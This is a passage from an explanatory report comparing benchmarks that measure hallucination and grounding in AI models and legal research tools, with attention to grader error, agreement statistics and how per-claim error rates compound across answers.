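Most professional tools do not answer from memory, so a closed-book score applies to them only in part. Jackson and colleagues defend testing memory because a model needs background knowledge to use its tools well. It has to recognise an acronym before it can search for it, and it has to notice that it doesn't know something before it will search at all. This argument is plausible, but AA-Omniscience does not test any model both with and without search, so it cannot show how much a better closed-book score improves a tool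 built on the model.

The closed-book result is probably too pessimistic in some respects. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial assistants with web search often abstained correctly on invented terms, apparently because the search found nothing, but they give no figures. They expect search to help less with rare terms that return a few poor matches, in languages other than English, and in organisations that restrict search for privacy reasons. Questions about a private insurance policy may face both poor matches and restricted search, because the policy isn't on the web and the insurer may not want its terms sent to a search engine.

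In other respects, the result overstates a model's reliability. A question answered by a single date or name gives the model one chance to be wrong, while each claim in a longer answer adds another. A closed-book test also gives the model no source to misread. A model could score 100 on AA-Omniscience and still report that clause 3 covers all water damage when given the text of the clause. To catch that error, someone has to compare the answer with the document.

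## Checking answers against documents, claim by claim

Two public rankings, Google's FACTS Grounding and Vectara's hallucination leaderboard, automate this comparison. Vectara sells search and hallucination-detection software. Both rankings give a model a document, instruct it to use nothing else, and run software that looks for statements the document doesn't support. They count grounding failures, so the remark about federal flood insurance in the warehouse example would count against a model even though it is true.

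### Tests that supply the document

Google DeepMind (2024) launched FACTS Grounding with 1,719 test items, about half of them public. According to *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), outside annotators wrote the items. Each item combines a web document, a request that the document can answer at some length, and an instruction to rely only on the document. One document covers how US appeals courts have treated a spending provision on medical marijuana, and the request is "What did the first circuit conclude?" The documents average 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words) and run to 32,000. Their subjects include finance, medicine and law.

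The annotators had to avoid requests that needed professional knowledge, calculation or complex reasoning, and Jacovi and colleagues checked every item by hand to remove any that did. This keeps the test focused on grounding but leaves out much of what a claims handler asks. To decide the warehouse claim, for example, a model has to work out that clause 11 narrows clause 3. A high FACTS score is therefore good evidence that a model can stay within a document, but weaker evidence that it can apply the document to a case.

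Because the documents come from the web, models may have seen them in training. Jacovi and colleagues reply that the requests are new, that the score rewards only use of the supplied text, and that all leading models have had much the same exposure. Similar exposure helps keep the ranking fair, but it could still raise every model's score. A model that remembers a document can answer from memory and still agree with the supplied text, which it can't do with a private document such as an insurance policy.

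In Vectara's test, the model's only task is to summarise an article. The version launched in November 2025 uses a private collection of more than 7,700 articles, up from 1,000, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. About half are simple, such as a first-person account of a panic attack. The rest are harder, such as a page from a technical manual on how a processor's pins determine the way it starts up. The model must keep its summary under 20% of the article's length and must not infer anything. Vectara's detection model, HHEM, then scores the summary from 0 to 1, and any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

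Fan and colleagues, who built the HalluHard benchmark, object that tests like these partly measure how well a model follows instructions. A model that adds a true fact from memory may have ignored the instruction to use only the supplied documents, but it hasn't invented anything. The objection matters to a researcher who wants to measure hallucination alone, but less to an insurer, which also needs the model to follow the instruction.

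### Vague answers and refusals

A model can pass a grounding check by saying almost nothing specific. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who supplies a company's financial report and asks why revenue fell in the third quarter. The model replies, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The report supports this statement, but the reply doesn't tell the user why revenue fell.

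FACTS Grounding uses automatic graders to check whether each response addresses the request well enough and whether the document supports all of it. A response that fails either check counts as inaccurate. A single unsupported claim fails the grounding check, however many supported claims surround it, but the graders ignore statements that need no support.

Vectara handles refusals differently. When a model replies that it can't summarise an article, Vectara leaves that article out of the hallucination rate. It publishes the share of articles the model did summarise, called the "answer rate", alongside the average summary length. A model can have a low hallucination rate and still refuse many articles. In a copy of the old ranking from August 2025, kept by Ecosyste.ms, Kimi-K2-Instruct had a hallucination rate of 1.1% but an answer rate of 89.5%. Out of 1,000 articles, it would have produced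 about 885 faithful summaries. Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a hallucination rate of 0.7% and no refusals, would have produced 993. Vectara's chart of the 25 best models on the new test leaves out any with an answer rate below 95%.

That rule catches refusals but not vague answers. A summary saying only that the manual describes the pins of a processor would count as answered and would probably pass. The average summary length might reveal this vagueness, but it doesn't affect the rate. FACTS protects better against vague answers, but it treats a refusal as no better than a false statement, which is what Kalai and colleagues object to in accuracy scores. This matters little in the FACTS test because every document contains an answer to its request. In practice, an insurance policy may not address a claims handler's question, and a high FACTS score doesn't show whether a model would notice.

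### How much the graders move the scores

In Google DeepMind's first published ranking, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 83.6%. A year later, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) put the best model at 74.2%. The lower score reflects a change in grading rather than worse models. The second version of the test keeps the same documents and requests but replaces the three original graders with two newer ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and gives them slightly different instructions, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

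| Model (December 2025) | Responses judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

Each figure has a margin of error of two to three points. Developers have since released successors to all these models. A newer model isn't necessarily better grounded, since GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro.

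The new graders often make mistakes. *The FACTS Leaderboard* compares their verdicts with human labels on 320 responses. People judged 252 of these fully grounded and 68 not. (These counts and those below are calculated from the published precision and recall.) Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 35 of the 68 ungrounded responses and failed 42 of the 252 grounded ones. GPT-5 was stricter, passing 22 of the ungrounded responses and failing 69 of the grounded ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human labels 76% of the time and GPT-5 72%. A program that passed every response would have agreed 79% of the time but found no errors. For this reason, the researchers chose their graders by a measure that gives grounded and ungrounded responses equal weight.

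These mistakes partly cancel out. On the 320 responses, the two graders' average pass rate would be about 70%, against 79% from the human labels. But if the graders made mistakes at these rates on every model, a model with no grounding failures would score only about 78%, and a model with one in every response would still score 42%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% would then be close to the maximum. Since o3 scored below 42%, either the rates differ between models or o3 lost many points for failing to address the request. In either case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score does not show that about a quarter of its answers contain a grounding failure.

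Models also tend to prefer their own output, so Jacovi and colleagues used graders from three companies. The second version dropped the grader from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and models from the two remaining companies, Google and OpenAI, took the top four places. That could be coincidence, as other OpenAI models did badly, but averaging a Google grader's scores with an OpenAI grader's does not correct any bias against a third company's models.

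Vectara's scores also changed when the test did. In the August 2025 copy, which used the old articles, the best models all had hallucination rates of around 1% or less. On the new articles, the leader, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had a rate of 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for complex articles and tended to rise with length. The leading model is small and cheap, while several of the weaker ones are known for their reasoning. Models trained to reason may do worse because they draw inferences, which the instructions forbid, but Vectara doesn't test this.

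All of Vectara's rates depend on HHEM, which Vectara also sells. Tamber, Bao and colleagues write in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that the limits they saw in current hallucination detectors motivated further work at the company. Small differences between models call for caution, and users would benefit from testing a shortlist on their own documents.

### Splitting an answer into claims

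A single verdict on a whole answer doesn't show a claims handler which sentence to distrust, so researchers began to split long answers into claims and check each one. Sewon Min and colleagues published an early method, FActScore, in 2023. It measures what they call factual precision, the share of the separate facts in a long text that a source supports. A model can raise its precision by making fewer and safer claims, so such tests usually also report recall, which is how much of the relevant information the answer contains.

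In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced the fixed source with a web search in their Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, or SAFE. A language model first rewrites each claim so that it makes sense by itself. The model then writes a search query and uses the results to write the next one. After five searches, it judges whether the results support the claim.

The searches return only snippets, the few lines a search engine shows under each link. Fan and colleagues note that the supporting passage may be deep in a document, in a table or a footnote, so SAFE can reject a true claim. In one of their examples, a model cited a particle physics review article for a claim about how certain hypothetical particles could affect a rare decay. SAFE rejected the claim because the snippets described the article only in general terms, but a grader that fetched the full text found the discussion of this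 effect. A misleading snippet can also cause SAFE to accept a false claim.

The questions also became too easy. On LongFact, the test that came with SAFE, GPT-5 family models hallucinated only about 1% of their claims, even without searching the web. Fan and colleagues attribute such results to the topics, which the web covers thoroughly.

### How HalluHard works

HalluHard tries to fix both problems with harder questions and a grader that reads whole documents. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues' study of legal research tools. Half of the research questions are about papers with 5 to 30 citations, which a model has probably seen little about, and half are about papers with more than 1,000. One medical question is how, according to authoritative guidelines, drugs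 called protein kinase inhibitors treat cancer.

For law, research and medicine, the test then runs as follows.

1. The model answers the opening question. An instruction attached to every question requires it to cite a source for each factual claim at the point where it makes the claim.
2. A second language model plays the user and writes a follow-up question based on the conversation so far. The first model answers with the whole conversation in view, and the exchange repeats once more, giving three answers.
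3. A program extracts claims that come with a citation and samples five from each answer. With 100 conversations per subject, this gives each model at most 1,500 claims in each subject.
4. For each claim, the grader searches the web in up to five rounds and stops when it has enough evidence. It opens a few of the pages, including PDFs, and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
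5. The grader decides whether the cited source exists as described, and whether it supports what the model attributes to it. If it can't decide, another model with its own web search takes over.

Fan and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two checks with a model's claim that SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The SimpleQA paper exists and the model cited it correctly, so the claim passes the reference check. But SimpleQA requires answers that don't change over time, so the claim fails the content check and counts as a hallucination.

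Both checks are strict. Under the instructions for legal claims, one wrong detail in a citation, such as the year or the court, fails the reference check, and a claim that the source only partly supports fails the content check. The rate therefore includes both nonexistent cases and small errors that a lawyer would quickly correct. Factual statements without citations aren't counted, so a model that didn't follow the instruction to cite sources would have fewer claims checked. Admissions of uncertainty don't count as hallucinations. Because five claims are sampled from every answer, a model gains no direct advantage by writing less, although it could still do better by making only safe claims.

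Coding answers are graded differently because programmers rarely cite sources. The grader checks the whole response for packages that don't exist, faulty installation commands and invented functions. A response with even one of these errors fails.

### What HalluHard found in February 2026

The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had an average hallucination rate of 30.2%. The table shows results for selected models.

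| Configuration | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% | 85.1% |

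The average mixes two units, because the coding column counts whole responses and the others count claims. Without coding, the gap between the two models with search grows from 8 points to 15 (30.6% and 45.7%). "Best" here means best among models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the only ones Fan and colleagues tested with search. Their grader couldn't open the links that Gemini returned, and the open models had no built-in search. Both companies have since replaced the tested models, and the figures are ten months old, so they are a poor guide to the rates of current systems, though the pattern of errors may last longer.

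Search greatly reduced hallucination rates in research and medicine. In law, it lowered Claude's rate by about 12 points but left GPT-5.2's slightly higher. In coding, it halved GPT-5.2's rate and raised Claude's a little. Even where search helped, it fixed reference errors much better than unsupported claims. On research questions, it cut Claude's missing or wrong references from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, but 29.5% of claims still lacked support in the source. A claim that cites a nonexistent source fails both checks. Subtracting the reference failures from the overall rate leaves the claims whose source exists but doesn't support them.

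| Research questions | Missing or wrong reference | Any failure | Correct reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 84.0% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.6% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 75.3% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 52.6% | 46.2% |

Search halved these failures for Claude but barely changed them for GPT-5.2, so nearly all of GPT-5.2's improvement came from better references. With GPT-5.2 and search, a reader who only confirmed that the sources exist would catch failures in 6.4% of claims and miss them in another 46.2%.

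Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found, so a model might have only a paper's title and abstract and fill in the rest without seeing the text. Claude also cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT-5.2 more often cited the papers. Part of Claude's lead may therefore come from citing sources that are easier to read, though a professional might still prefer a citation of the original paper.

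More reasoning had mixed effects on error rates. GPT-5.2's error rate on legal questions fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% with a little, rose to 33.5% at the medium setting and fell to 25.7% at the highest. Claude's stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Models that reason more also tend to write longer answers with more citations, so an answer can contain as many errors even when the rate per claim is lower.

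In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues compared obscure but real artworks and papers with invented ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the real ones. A made-up title may match nothing in a model's memory, while an obscure paper may have left just enough trace to encourage a guess. An insurer's rarely used endorsement is more like the obscure paper. Jung and Gonen, by contrast, found high failure rates for invented terms, perhaps because terms like "hemophilia lymphoma" combine familiar words.

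### Errors that carry over

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as conversations went on. Fan and colleagues argue that a model treats its own earlier mistakes as established facts. They counted how many wrong references from a model's first answer to a research question appeared again later. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166 (20%), and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%).

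The counts show that some wrong references were repeated, but most never came back, so repetition may not explain the whole rise. The follow-up questions may also have been harder because they asked for more specific detail. A direct test of repetition would be to correct the first answer before continuing the conversation and check whether the later rates fell. In coding, the rates fell over the three turns, which Fan and colleagues attribute to requests narrowing from building a program to fixing one function.

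An early misreading is a danger for a claims handler. If a model's first answer misreads clause 3 as covering all water damage, the handler may next ask how much the insurer should pay, and the model will answer with that mistake already in the conversation.

### How far to trust HalluHard's grader

To check the grader, two postgraduate students independently extracted and judged the claims in ten answers to research questions. This took about ten hours and produced some 120 claims. The extraction program missed none of the claims the students found, and it found seven that one or both had missed. On whether the sources supported the claims, the grader agreed with the students' consensus 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. On whether the references were correct, the grader agreed with the students 97.0% of the time.

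For law, one annotator reviewed 100 of the grader's verdicts and agreed with 94% of those on references and 86% of those on content. This is somewhat weaker evidence, because a reviewer who has seen a verdict may be inclined to accept it. Fan and colleagues report no similar check for medicine or coding.

A grader error rate of 12% is large relative to a hallucination rate of 30%. If the grader disagreed with people equally often about Claude's research claims, and every disagreement were a false alarm, the true share of unsupported claims would be about 17% instead of 29.5%. If every disagreement were a missed error, it would be about 42%. The grader made mistakes in both directions, so the true share is probably nearer the middle. The 22-point gap on content between Claude and GPT-5.2 with search is too wide for ordinary grading noise to explain, though such noise could explain a gap of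 two or three points.

Many of the disagreements concern how strict to be. The grader failed one reference that the human annotator had accepted, because the citation gave the article's last page as 644 instead of 645. In a legal example, the grader was too lenient and accepted a trademark case about the name "Fish-Fri" as support for a general rule on puns and double meanings. The annotator rejected the citation because the court had treated the name as descriptive without setting out any such rule. Being too lenient in this way is the more serious mistake in insurance, where a dispute can depend on whether a court stated a principle or only decided one case.

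### Research agents

HalluHard checks what a model writes in a conversation. A research agent works longer without supervision as it plans, runs many searches, takes notes and writes a report. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) built DeepHalluBench to examine the whole process. They reconstructed each agent's visible steps from its web page, split them into separate actions and claims, and compared the claims with the documents the agent had retrieved.

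Checking each claim against the retrieved documents can separate two kinds of grounding failure. A fabricated claim has no support in anything the agent retrieved. A misattributed claim has support in one of the retrieved documents, but not in the one the agent cites. For example, an agent might cite clause 3 for a condition that appears in clause 11. The statement is right, but a reader who follows the citation will not find the condition.

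| Agent | Fabricated | Misattributed | Total | User's conditions neglected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 22.0% | 18.8% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 22.0% | 18.4% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 22.1% | 4.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 22.8% | 10.5% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 27.7% | No figure |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 32.0% | 28.5% |

Zhan and colleagues ran two open-source agents on a large pool of questions and kept the 75 that produced the most hallucinations. They added 25 questions that they made unanswerable by changing a detail such as a date. The resulting rates therefore don't represent everyday use, and the table is more useful for comparing types of failure. Four agents have almost the same total, but OpenAI's fabricated about twice as many claims as it misattributed, while Gemini's and Qwen's were evenly split between the two. A better citation step could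 fix the misattributed claims but not the fabricated ones.

The last column covers an error that claim checking misses. If a user asks for full-time jobs and the agent never checks for that condition, its report may be useless even if every claim in it is sound. OpenAI's agent did much better on this measure than the other agents that have a figure in the column.

Zhan and colleagues also try to measure evidence that an agent found and then ignored. They group the retrieved passages by meaning and rank the groups by relevance to the question. An ignored group incurs a penalty of

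size × (number of lower-ranked groups that the agent used) / rank

If an agent ignores the top-ranked group, which has four passages, and uses three groups below it, the penalty is 4 × 3 / 1, or 12. If it ignores a group of the same size in fourth place and uses one group below it, the penalty is 4 × 1 / 4, or 1. Dividing the total penalty by the worst possible result gives a score from 0 to 1, and the six agents ranged from 0.10 for Salesforce to 0.48 for Grok. This measure comes closer than the others to capturing the missing condition in the warehouse example, where the model was given clause 11 and left it out. But it bases relevance on similar wording and meaning, so a short clause that reverses the outcome would add little to the penalty if it ranked low, and an agent could be penalized for skipping a long passage that repeated information it already had.

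All five agents with a reported figure based fewer than 2% of their actions on an earlier hallucination. Zhan and colleagues still name such propagation as a major cause of failure. Both can be true, because one misguided early search can shape everything after it, but the low rate suggests that most errors in these reports arise in other ways.

The claim checker was right 95.2% of the time on FEVER, a standard fact-checking test, and 87.3% on a harder scientific one. Two annotators labelled about 8,800 actions, claims and other units from 20 research runs, and their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The researchers then used those labels to improve the evaluator over three rounds, so its good final result on the same runs is partly due to tuning. A fresh set of runs would have been a better test.

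### From the claim to the whole answer

Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on about 26% of FACTS responses, and Claude Opus 4.5 with search failed on about 30% of HalluHard claims. The figures look alike, but they describe very different levels of reliability. If a share p of claims is wrong and the errors are independent, then the share of answers with n claims that contain at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

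If each claim in a 20-claim answer independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so about 64% of such answers contain at least one error.

| Claims that are wrong | Answers of 5 claims with an error | Answers of 10 claims | Answers of 20 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | over 99% |

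The formula can also estimate the error rate per claim from the failure rate per response. If a FACTS response typically made ten claims, a failure rate of 26% would correspond to an error rate of about 3% per claim, a tenth of the HalluHard rate. Much of that difference comes from the tasks, since FACTS supplies a short document and HalluHard requires the model to find its own sources on difficult subjects. An insurer that wanted 95% of its 20-claim answers to be free of errors would need an error rate per claim of about 0.26%, or one in 390.

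In practice, errors are not independent. A model that misreads a clause may go on to make four more claims that depend on the misreading. It may also cite the same nonexistent case twice. A search that returns last year's policy can cause errors throughout an answer. Some questions are also harder than others, so their answers tend to contain more errors.

Suppose the average is still 5%, but 1% of claims are wrong on the easy 80% of questions and 21% are wrong on the hard 20%. Then 18% of the easy answers and 99% of the hard ones contain an error, so the overall share is 34% instead of 64%. In the extreme case, one answer in 20 is wrong in every claim and the rest are perfect, so only 5% of answers contain an error. Errors can also be spread more evenly than chance would produce. If every answer had exactly one wrong claim out of 20, the rate per claim would still be 5%, but every answer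 would contain an error.

The error rate per claim can't settle how many answers are safe to use, because errors can cluster in the same answers. In the GPT-5 system that Das and colleagues tested on data protection law, errors clustered slightly: fewer answers contained an error than if errors had occurred independently. An insurer is better off counting faulty answers directly, on its own questions. Because errors tend to cluster, a handler who finds one wrong claim in an answer has good reason to check all the others.

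## Lawyers and clinicians grading answers

Software can check each claim in an answer against the warehouse policy, but it takes someone who knows insurance to notice that the answer should have mentioned clause 11. Researchers therefore also ask lawyers and clinicians to grade answers. An expert can assess a whole answer, including what it leaves out, and judge how much an error matters. But experts are slow and expensive, and on some questions two of them agree hardly more often than they would by chance.

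### How an expert-graded study works

Whoever writes the questions decides what the test measures. Law firms can supply questions from their everyday practice. Academics testing a marketing claim may prefer harder ones, and a company testing its own product can pick tasks the product handles well. Some researchers preregister a study by filing the questions and methods with a public registry before they see any answers, so they can't quietly drop questions that weaken their result.

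Graders also need something to compare an answer with. A reference answer is one that an expert writes in advance. It suits questions with one right conclusion, though a grader may mark down a short answer for omitting details that the reference happens to include. A rubric instead lists criteria, each worth a number of points. For the warehouse claim, a rubric might give 5 points for finding the condition in clause 11 and 3 for asking whether a roofer had inspected the roof, and deduct 6 for telling the owner that the insurer will pay. An answer that only found the condition would score 5 out of 8. Rubrics are good for catching omissions, but an answer that invents an endorsement may lose no points if no criterion covers it.

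Knowing an answer's source can sway a grader, so a blind study hides it. Organisers can easily remove product names and links, but style is harder to disguise because lawyers tend to write shorter answers than chatbots.

A grader who only counts errors treats a wrong year in a citation the same as a wrong decision on cover, so some studies add a severity scale.

Two experts sometimes grade the same answer differently. The organisers can average the grades, call in a third grader, or ask the two to discuss the answer until they agree. Averaging takes the least work, but it hides the disagreement, since grades of 3 and 1 have the same average as two grades of 2. In a careful study, the organisers have the graders work separately at first and report how often they agreed.

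### Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement flatters graders when errors are rare. Two people who pass nearly everything will agree nearly all the time, even if they never pick out the same error. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose graders A and B both check 100 answers from a set with few errors and 100 from a set with many.

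| | Errors rare | Errors common |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark the answer wrong | 1 | 47 |
| Only A marks it wrong | 3 | 3 |
| Only B marks it wrong | 3 | 3 |
| Both pass it | 93 | 47 |
| Observed agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Chance agreement | 92.3% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.22 | 0.88 |

In the set with few errors, each grader marks 4 of the 100 answers wrong. By chance, both would mark an answer wrong 0.04 × 0.04 of the time and both would pass it 0.96 × 0.96 of the time, for an expected agreement of 92.3%. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or 0.22. The graders disagree about six answers in each set, but here those are six of the seven answers that either grader marked wrong. A grader who passed all 100 answers without reading them would agree with A 96% of the time, and kappa would be 0.

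Kappa tends to fall when one verdict dominates, so a kappa from a set with few errors isn't directly comparable with one from a set with many. If a study publishes the four counts, readers can judge the agreement for themselves.

### Commercial legal research tools in 2024

By early 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate American legal research, were advertising AI tools that retrieved material from legal databases and supposedly avoided hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) at Stanford and Yale tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, on 202 preregistered questions.

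| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | What are the four fair use factors? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Can a private litigant in the Eighth Circuit sue under a given section of the Voting Rights Act? |
| False premise | 22 | Find a case in which a pedestrian stole sunlight from someone's solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case? |

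Graders marked an answer incorrect if it contained any false statement, however minor. They then checked the citations in correct answers. For example, an answer that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is correct. It is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which doesn't support the point, and ungrounded if it cites nothing. Incorrect and misgrounded answers counted as hallucinations, while refusals and ungrounded answers counted as incomplete.

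Graders using this scheme judge the whole product, so an answer that faithfully reports an overruled case still counts as a hallucination. In a trial run, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion with the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court had discarded in 2022. It cited a real case that no court had overturned, but that case relied on the discarded standard.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
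|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

The last column, calculated from the others, changes how Ask Practical Law AI compares with Lexis+ AI. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as rarely, but mainly because it often failed to give a complete answer. It could search only Thomson Reuters' own practice articles, not cases and statutes.

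GPT-4, a general model that the researchers tested for comparison, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The comparison favours the legal tools because GPT-4 had no documents or search and was instructed not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which discourages a model from admitting doubt.

Checking that the cited cases exist would miss many of the errors. Westlaw's tool reported that *Robers v. United States* had established a rule about fraudulent loans, but the Supreme Court had held the opposite. In a case about the online game Second Life, it presented the defendant company's promise to recognise players' intellectual property as a ruling by the court. It also stated that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do.

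The researchers compared the hallucinated answers with the documents each tool had retrieved. Faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations and 28% of those from Lexis+ AI. The most common problem for Lexis+ AI was poor retrieval, which contributed to 47%. For example, when asked about the "moral wrong doctrine" in criminal law, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated idea with a similar name. Better retrieval would help with that error but not with the one involving *Robers*.

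Longer answers are also more likely to be graded as hallucinated, because one false statement is enough. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If Lexis+ AI's answers had been as long as Westlaw's, with the same rate of errors per word, about 26% of them would have contained a hallucination instead of 17%. Length may therefore explain roughly half the gap between the two products' hallucination rates.

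One of three graders marked each answer, and a fourth then independently marked a sample of 48. The two labels matched on 41 of the 48 answers (85.4%), with a kappa of 0.77. That is good agreement for legal work, though the sample is small. The researchers don't mention hiding from the graders which product wrote each answer. They later rechecked every answer labeled as a hallucination and changed very little, but rechecking only those answers can't reveal errors that the graders missed.

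Magesh and colleagues are academics and had no product to sell. They deliberately chose hard questions, partly in response to the vendors' advertising, and they don't offer the rates as an estimate of how often lawyers meet hallucinations in ordinary use. They wanted to find out whether retrieval had solved the problem, and a rate of one answer in six is enough to show that it hadn't. They kept the same figures in the version that the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published in 2025.

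The rates are out of date because the researchers ran the questions between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after they finished testing the first. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) recommends caution with the study for the same reason.

### AI products against practising lawyers

These results don't show whether a lawyer would have done better. Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems, included lawyers in its next legal study, *VLAIR* (2025). The study compared three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers from a US firm, who could use any research tool except generative AI. Six large law firms, including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith, helped write 200 questions typical of private practice, with reference answers. Vals AI collected the products' answers in July 2025 and later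 dropped one question for naming the wrong jurisdiction.

Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers blind. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%. At least two people graded each answer, Vals AI averaged their grades, and a third person checked every score of zero.

The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the legal products averaged 80%, the same as ChatGPT. The lawyers scored 71% on accuracy, according to a press release from Alexi. On sources, the legal products outscored ChatGPT by an average of 6 points.

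An accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of the answers were right. Graders gave 3 points for an answer with no errors of fact or law, 2 for one with minor errors or omissions, 1 for one with errors serious enough to make it unreliable, and 0 for a wrong answer or none. Two very different products could both score 80%:

- One gives 80 flawless answers and 20 wrong ones.
- The other gives 40 flawless answers and 60 with minor faults.

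Under Magesh and colleagues' rule, the product with 20 wrong answers would have a hallucination rate of 20%. The other product's rate could be as high as 60% if all its minor faults were false statements. Vals AI's score is useful for ranking products, but nobody can convert it into an error rate.

The lawyers had fewer zero scores than the AI products, even though their average was lower. Vals AI suggests that the lawyers often reached the right conclusion but wrote short answers that left out parts of the reference answer. On whether the Federal Trade Commission can regulate nonprofit organisations, they gave the basic rule without its exceptions and scored 18%, while every AI product scored at least 80%. On a question about sales through an "unlicensed broker", the lawyers recognised it as a securities question and scored 100%. AI products scored as low as 3%, some because they thought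 it was about real estate. A claims manager might reasonably prefer the lawyers' pattern of errors, since an incomplete answer is often easier to fix than one about the wrong area of law.

Some features of the design may have helped the AI products. Vals AI asked each product every question at least three times and doesn't explain how it chose which answer to show the graders, whereas the lawyers answered once. The graders could probably recognize some of the lawyers' answers by their length. On the other hand, the test didn't allow follow-up questions, which a real user could have asked.

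The published margins are also hard to reconcile. Vals AI reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of questions, by an average of 31 points, and that where the lawyers did better, they won by an average of 9 points. If the lawyers won on the other 25%, the AI products would lead by about 21 points overall. The actual lead was between 5 and 9 points, so Vals AI must have calculated the margins in some other way.

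Vals AI discloses that at least one participant is also its customer, but who took part probably matters more, because vendors join by choice and can withdraw before publication. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, and that vLex, another large research company, agreed to take part and then withdrew. If companies withdraw when they expect bad results, the published scores will be better than those of the market as a whole. Without Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, the study also can't show whether the products that Magesh and colleagues tested have improved.

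### A vendor's test of its own product

Thomson Reuters has since built its own test, CoCoBench. *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* (Alexander, 2026), by the company's head of AI reliability for its CoCounsel products, describes hundreds of tasks that lawyers wrote, each with a reference answer. More than 100 legal experts contributed. The tasks are much longer than a research question. In one, written by a former antitrust partner at a large law firm, a client sends its lawyer an antitrust complaint, and the system has to identify the claims, research possible defences and write the client a memo.

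*When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, August 2026) reports results for CoCounsel Legal on 50 tasks. The company estimates that a lawyer would need about six hours for each task, and the product took less than eight minutes. Experienced attorneys judged its work stronger than the reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks.

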